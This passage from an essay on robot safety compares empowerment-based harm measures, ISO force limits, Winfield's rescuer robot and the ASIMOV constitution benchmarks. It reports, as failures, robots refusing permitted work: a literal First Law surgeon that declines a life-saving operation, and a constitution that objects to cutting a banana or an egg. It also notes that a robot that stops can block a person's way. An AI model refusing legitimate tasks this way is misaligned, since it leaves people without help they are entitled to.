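But the bias is much weaker than before. A robot that adds up empowerment would choose a 70% chance of saving the more mobile person over saving the other for certain. With ξ, η and ρ at 1, that chance would have to be above 95%, and with ξ = 2, above 99%. In most real emergencies, differences in the chance of success would probably decide whom the robot saves.

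The calculation also has to keep dead people in the sum. If the robot left them out, each one's contribution would fall from 1 to zero, the same as that of someone with unlimited power, so killing people would raise the score.

### The last bit of choice

Suppose two people can each reach two goals, so that each has one bit of power. With ξ = 1, their total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, that person contributes 1 and the other still contributes more than 0, however powerful they become, so the total exceeds 1. No gain to the second person can therefore make up for the first person's loss. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in the 2025 version for this reason, and they connect it with the idea that every individual has minimal rights.

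The 2026 paper proves a more general result. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be justified by raising k other people from 1 bit each to any level, as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

This protects the person against gains to one other person when ξ = 1, to three others when ξ = 2, and to 127 others when ξ = 7.

People who start with more options have stronger protection. If a robot permanently held a person who could reach 41 cells, that person's contribution to the total would rise from 1/41 to 1. Giving anyone else with 41 cells more power, even unlimited power, would lower the total by less than 1/41. No benefit to 40 such people could therefore justify holding the person, and a benefit to 41 could do so only if each became able to reach at least 1,681 goals. By contrast, a robot that added up bits of empowerment over 4 steps would hold someone in place to give eight other people phones.

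This restores part of the protection that a prohibition provides. The robot can't take away someone's last choices merely because a few others would benefit, and this follows from the formula without a separate rule. But the robot can still take options from a person who would have plenty left, if others gain enough. By Heitzig and Potham's figures, taking one option from a person who has many is acceptable if someone equally well off gains two, or if someone with twice as many gains five.

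The protection also fails when killing one person would spare several others an equal loss. If two people are about to die and the robot can save them by killing a third, the total loss falls from about 2 to about 1, so the robot kills. Nozick's side constraint would forbid this. Because being held permanently counts as much as dying, the robot would also kill one person to free two others from that fate.

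The protection also doesn't cover injuries that leave a person's goals within reach. If the list of goals doesn't mention pain, the robot could inflict such burns on any number of people to let one person reach one more cell.

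## Harm rules in working robots, and what empowerment could add to them

Robots that work near people already follow harm rules, and none of those rules would let a robot burn one person to give another one more place to go. Standards for industrial robots limit how hard a robot may press on a person's body. Researchers in Bristol programmed a small robot to predict and prevent accidents. Google DeepMind has given robots written rules that a language model reads. These rules cover some of what empowerment misses, including pain, but they do little to protect a person's freedom to act.

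### Limits on force and speed

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition includes much of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A robot can meet these requirements by staying far enough from people to stop before someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second reaches it. It can also touch people if the contact stays within limits on force and pressure.

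The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers at the University of Mainz in Germany pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, raising the pressure until it began to hurt. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the values recorded at that point, so people with lower thresholds would feel some pain at the limit. The force limits draw on published research into minor injuries.

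| Part of the body | Force limit when clamped (newtons) | Force limit in a brief impact (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | no value, because robots should avoid hitting the head |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Hand | 140 | 280 |
| Thigh | 220 | 440 |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. The energy of the impact compresses the spring until the force reaches its peak:

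½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F/√(μk).

Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the force limit, and μ combines the moving mass of the robot, m_R, with the mass of the body part, m_H, using 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. A robot with a moving mass of 20 kilograms could then hit someone's chest at no more than 0.49 metres per second. The limit for a free hand is higher, at 1.34 metres per second, because a hand weighs only about 0.6 kilograms and gives way.

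A robot can obey these limits without any notion of harm. They also account for pain directly, which channel capacity cannot do. But they cover only a narrow range of harms. Limits on contact force don't cover the temperature of the soup a robot is carrying, so engineers have to address such hazards separately when they assess the risks of each installation. The limits also allow a robot to block someone's way indefinitely, and they don't require it to help anyone. Because the volunteers were healthy adults, the limits may be too high for a frail person who bruises easily.

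### A programmed First Law

Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tried to build the missing duty to help into a robot. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), they describe experiments with e-pucks, wheeled robots a few centimetres across. One robot followed a simplified First Law, and others stood in for people and could wander into a virtual hole in the floor. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions.

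Every half second, the rescuer simulated how each of its possible next actions would affect itself and the stand-in human. It scored each outcome 0 if the human was safe, 4 if the two robots collided and 10 if the human fell into the hole. If all its actions were equally safe for the human, it carried on towards its own goal. Otherwise it chose the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human, even if that meant a collision.

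In trials with one human heading for the hole, the rescuer moved into the human's path every time, and the human turned away to avoid a collision. The researchers then added a second human, also heading for the hole. In 14 of 33 trials, the rescuer saved neither. In the other 19, it usually saved one and occasionally both.

The failures arose because the rescuer recalculated every half second without remembering its previous choice. As the robots moved, first one human and then the other seemed better to save, and the rescuer kept changing direction until it was too late for both. Empowerment would not have prevented this, because two people in equal danger stand to lose the same number of bits, and a robot that recalculated the scores every half second could hesitate in the same way. It would need another rule to make it stick with its choice.

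These experiments show that a robot can follow a version of the First Law, including the inaction clause, without understanding language. To achieve this, Winfield and colleagues decided in advance what counted as harm and how bad it was, scoring a fall as 10 and a collision as 4. The robot could not recognise any other danger.

### Rules that a language model reads

Language models can recognise many dangers that nobody has listed for them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this when given a "constitution", a list of rules placed at the start of the model's instructions. People wrote some of the constitutions, including Asimov's Three Laws. The researchers generated others from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change to the scene, such as adding a small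 child beside the robot, and another edited the picture. The first model then described good and bad actions in the new scene and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones.

The resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, also includes questions based on hospital injury reports and on ethical dilemmas. A model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution, and the researchers compare its answers with human judgements. To test how much of the guidance comes from the rules themselves, they also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people.

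| Rules given to the model | Normal instructions | Told to invert good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten automatic amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With normal instructions, the Three Laws made little difference. The question was vaguer without a constitution, so even the small improvement may not be due to the laws. On the questions based on injury reports, Gemini scored slightly lower with the Three Laws than without them (87.6% compared with 89.7%), while GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher (92.0% compared with 90.6%). The set had only 163 human labels, so these gaps amount to a few answers. Even without the laws, both models' answers roughly matched what people consider harmful.

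The inverted test shows that that knowledge is stored in the model. The rule "Do not injure a human being" doesn't define injury, so it works only as well as the model's judgement of what counts as one. A rule against leaving a fenced area needs much less interpretation. The best constitution held up well because it was specific, but it was almost 300,000 characters long, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for people to check.

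Google DeepMind updated the benchmark twice in the following year and a half. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos of developing accidents and questions about the physical limits of particular robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests models that direct a robot through a whole task. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close, withhold tasks the robot probably can't do, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear.

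The launch announcement gave no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, but Google DeepMind did publish results on two related tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the figures:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting a person within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

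Google DeepMind's robotics model improved greatly in about four months. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. In November, Google DeepMind released a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as a further advance in safety.

### What remains of the 2017 argument

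When Salge and Polani proposed empowerment, they argued that robots could not obey "do no harm" because they could not understand it. This is no longer true of dangers described in words. In September 2025, the three best models that Jindal and colleagues tested averaged 92.3% accuracy at identifying the most likely injury in a written scenario. A designer can now give a robot the First Law in plain English and expect it to recognise most ordinary ways of hurting someone.

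The argument from ambiguity has held up better. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that follows the First Law literally and refuses to perform a life-saving operation because it would injure the patient. In live tests of a generated constitution, their system mistakenly objected to cutting a banana because it was fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, citing a rule against harming living things, though people disagree about whether that rule should cover an egg.

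The researchers tried to remove such problems automatically by having a language model invent a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, then amend the rule to cover it. For the First Law, this replaced the absolute ban with an instruction to minimise harm, which permits the surgery but brings back the trade-offs that a ban was meant to exclude. Five rounds of amendment raised one generated constitution's average score across normal and inverted instructions from 68.7% to 80.6%, but lowered the Three Laws' average from 75.1% to 68.3%.

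Long constitutions can also contain conflicting rules. Sermanet and colleagues screened new rules for overlap and ethical conflicts while building their constitutions, but left detecting and resolving any remaining conflicts to future work. Asimov ranked his laws to settle such conflicts, but Speedy still ran in circles. Winfield's rescuer got stuck even though it had only one law to follow.

Perception is the most serious remaining weakness, because a robot can't apply a rule to a danger it hasn't noticed. In 2025 tests by Jindal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. When asked to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an accident, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time. Models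 asked to point to objects that a particular robot could safely handle broke the stated limits in at least 38.6% of cases.

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps, but a model that scores 93.0% at detecting people still misses about one case in 14. Standards for industrial machinery typically require a safety stop to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Test questions aren't directly comparable to hours of operation, but nobody would accept a stop that failed in one encounter out of 14. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the people-detecting stop in its earlier models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for the July model, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare.

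Even a perfect benchmark score would leave some questions about a robot's safety unanswered. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for focusing on narrow judgements, such as whether to accept or refuse an instruction. Its own tests include whether a robot should recover from a problem by itself or have a person take over.

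Many responses that ASIMOV-Agentic rewards, such as refusing, stopping and asking, are also ways of not acting. They are sensible when a robot is unsure, but Salge's objection to the emergency stop still applies. A robot that halts in a doorway because someone has come close may block that person's way.

### Why empowerment has not reached working robots

Empowerment could help a robot decide where else to stand, but only if designers can calculate it. If each step on the open grid takes half a second, a person has about 10⁸⁴ possible action sequences in one minute, and no computer could examine them all.

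This isn't really an obstacle if the model only includes a person's position. A program can search outwards from where the person is standing and mark each cell once, however many routes lead to it. The person can reach only 29,041 cells within a minute, and an ordinary computer can mark them all in a fraction of a second. The problem gets harder when the model also includes what people do with their hands. If a room contains ten objects that could each be in any of 20 places, they have about ten trillion possible arrangements. Random events make the problem harder still, because the program must then compare probabilities instead of marking cells.

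By 2017, researchers already had several shortcuts for computing empowerment. One treats the outcome as proportional to the action plus Gaussian noise, so a formula can replace most of the search. Salge and Polani also cite a 2015 neural-network method that doesn't need an explicit model of how actions lead to outcomes.

Vivek Myers and colleagues went further in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They train neural networks on recorded interactions to tell which later situation really followed from a person's action and which came from elsewhere in the data. The more the action helps the networks tell them apart, the more influence the person had. In the terms used for channel capacity, the networks estimate

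I(A; S⁺ | s) = the average of log₂ [p(s⁺ | s, a) / p(s⁺ | s)],

where s is the present situation, a is the person's action and s⁺ is the situation at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. The program never lists sequences of actions, so a longer horizon no longer multiplies the work exponentially. Myers and colleagues trained assistants this way in a grid world with obstacles and in a cooking game, and the assistants did better than those trained with earlier empowerment methods.

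This largely solves the problem of enumerating actions, but a person's habits affect their score again, because the networks learn from what people do and don't search for the pattern of choices with the greatest influence. This could be a serious flaw in a care home. If a resident rarely got up, the data would contain little evidence that they could, and the robot might calculate no loss of empowerment from parking between their chair and the door.

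The people in those experiments were simulated. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to a programming assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the real choices to the user. Eighteen people tried it and preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This is good evidence that real people can like an assistant trained for empowerment, but the study did not involve a robot.

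There appears to be no published test in which a physical robot near people chose its actions by estimating their empowerment. The robot that followed a person around a room in 2013 protected its own empowerment instead. Salge and Polani note that its designers hard-coded it to follow the person and left the person's behaviour out of its model. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot in simulation, with a reward for stopping and waiting when someone was close, and then ran it among people in real buildings.

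Vaglio and colleagues' robot also shows how hard it is to model a person. Most mobile robots carry a laser scanner 10 to 20 centimetres above the floor, where it detects people only as pairs of shins. It misses a shoe that extends 20 to 30 centimetres in front of the ankle. Vaglio and colleagues handled this by simulating feet and legs during training. But a scanner at that height can't detect whether a person is holding a kettle, leaning on a stick or reaching for a light switch.

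### Limits first, then empowerment

Designers don't have to choose between harm rules and empowerment. Salge and Polani themselves ask for "good secondary criteria" by which a robot could choose between several ways of achieving the same result. A robot could use the harm rules to rule out actions, then its task to narrow down the rest, and empowerment to choose among those that remain:

1. Discard every action that would exceed the limits on force, speed or distance, break a written safety rule, or carry more than a set risk of the robot injuring someone.
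2. Of the remaining actions, keep those that accomplish the task about equally well.
3. Take the one that leaves people with the most empowerment on average.

Because empowerment comes last, tiny differences in it can't override everything else, as they would if it came first. But one action will nearly always finish the task a fraction of a second sooner than the others, so empowerment would almost never affect the choice unless the second step allowed some tolerance. A designer might let the robot finish up to five seconds later than the fastest action would, for example. A larger allowance would give people's options more influence.

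The robot also needs instructions for when every action breaks a limit. The usual instruction is to stop, but if someone is leaning on the robot for support, it may have to keep moving with them. Winfield's rescuer used a reasonable alternative and chose whichever action was least dangerous for the human.

Robots already combine safeguards in layers. OODA Loop describes AutoRT, an earlier Google DeepMind system in which a language model selected tasks under a written constitution, and the robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a threshold, whatever task the model had selected. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body, but they have built only the part that compares instructions with a constitution. Empowerment would add a layer, the only one that favoured some permitted actions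 over others for the sake of people's freedom.

In the closest existing experiment, van der Heiden and colleagues gave a simulated navigation robot an objective that combined people's empowerment with a penalty for collisions. A large enough gain in empowerment could outweigh the penalty, a trade-off that a hard limit would rule out.

### A care robot choosing where to stand

Suppose a care robot is holding a bowl of hot soup while a resident gets ready to eat. The room is 5 cells by 5, and a one-cell doorway in the middle of one wall opens into a hall. The resident stands two steps from the doorway. A safety rule keeps the robot at least two cells from the resident while it carries anything hot, and its task requires it to wait within three cells of them. If the robot weren't there, the resident could reach 28 cells over 4 steps, so their empowerment would be 4.81 bits.

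| Where the robot waits | Distance from the resident (cells) | Cells the resident can reach | Empowerment (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far corner of the room | 5 | 28 | 4.81 | Too far away for the task |
| Right beside the resident | 1 | 27 | 4.75 | Forbidden by the safety rule |
| Corner near the doorway | 3 | 27 | 4.75 | Chosen |
| In the doorway | 2 | 23 | 4.52 | Allowed, but blocks the way out |

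A robot that considered only empowerment would wait in the far corner, where it is no use. If it also considered its task, it would rank the near corner and the spot at the resident's elbow equally, since standing in either would take one cell away from the resident. The burn from a spilled bowl might not reduce the number of cells at all. The safety rule stops the robot from standing beside the resident but still allows it to stand in the doorway. If the robot also considers empowerment, it will choose the near corner, because blocking the doorway would take away four more cells.

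The limits prevent some of the worst results of using empowerment alone. The robot can't scald someone to keep a distant cell free, or injure a resident's legs because a motorised wheelchair would make up for the injury. It also can't expose someone to a substantial risk of death from its own actions in return for a small gain in options, if the designers have set the permitted risk low enough and the robot estimates the actual risk correctly.

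Other failures remain because they don't involve the robot injuring anyone. Once the resident had moved to a chair five steps from the doorway, the robot would lock the door if that made its task easier, for instance by keeping them in the room until the soup was finished. A rule against locking people in would prevent this, but the limits on force and speed don't include one. The robot would also put a bottle of drain cleaner within the resident's reach, unless it had a rule about dangerous substances or counted the chance that the resident would drink it as a risk from its own action.

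Empowerment would still give the robot no reason to stop the resident from taking a slow poison, or to offer a painkiller for pain that doesn't limit them. A language model might do better in both cases. In one written scenario from Jindal and colleagues' benchmark, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth, and models have to recognise the danger of poisoning and judge whether telling the grandmother would help.

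Language models might also make empowerment unnecessary in the soup example. A designer could write "do not wait in doorways", or ask the model where a considerate helper would stand. Either approach would be easier to explain to the resident than a 0.23-bit difference in empowerment, and would take far less modelling.

Empowerment would have to improve on written rules in cases that nobody anticipated. A robot might stand in front of a light switch, or between a resident and their walking frame. A calculation that included the switch and the frame would detect both problems without a separate rule for each, and would show which position restricts the resident less. But a person or a model would first have to include those objects. Researchers could test whether this is worthwhile by giving two groups of robots the same safety limits, adding written advice to one group and an empowerment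 calculation to the other, and comparing how often people have to ask the robots to move.
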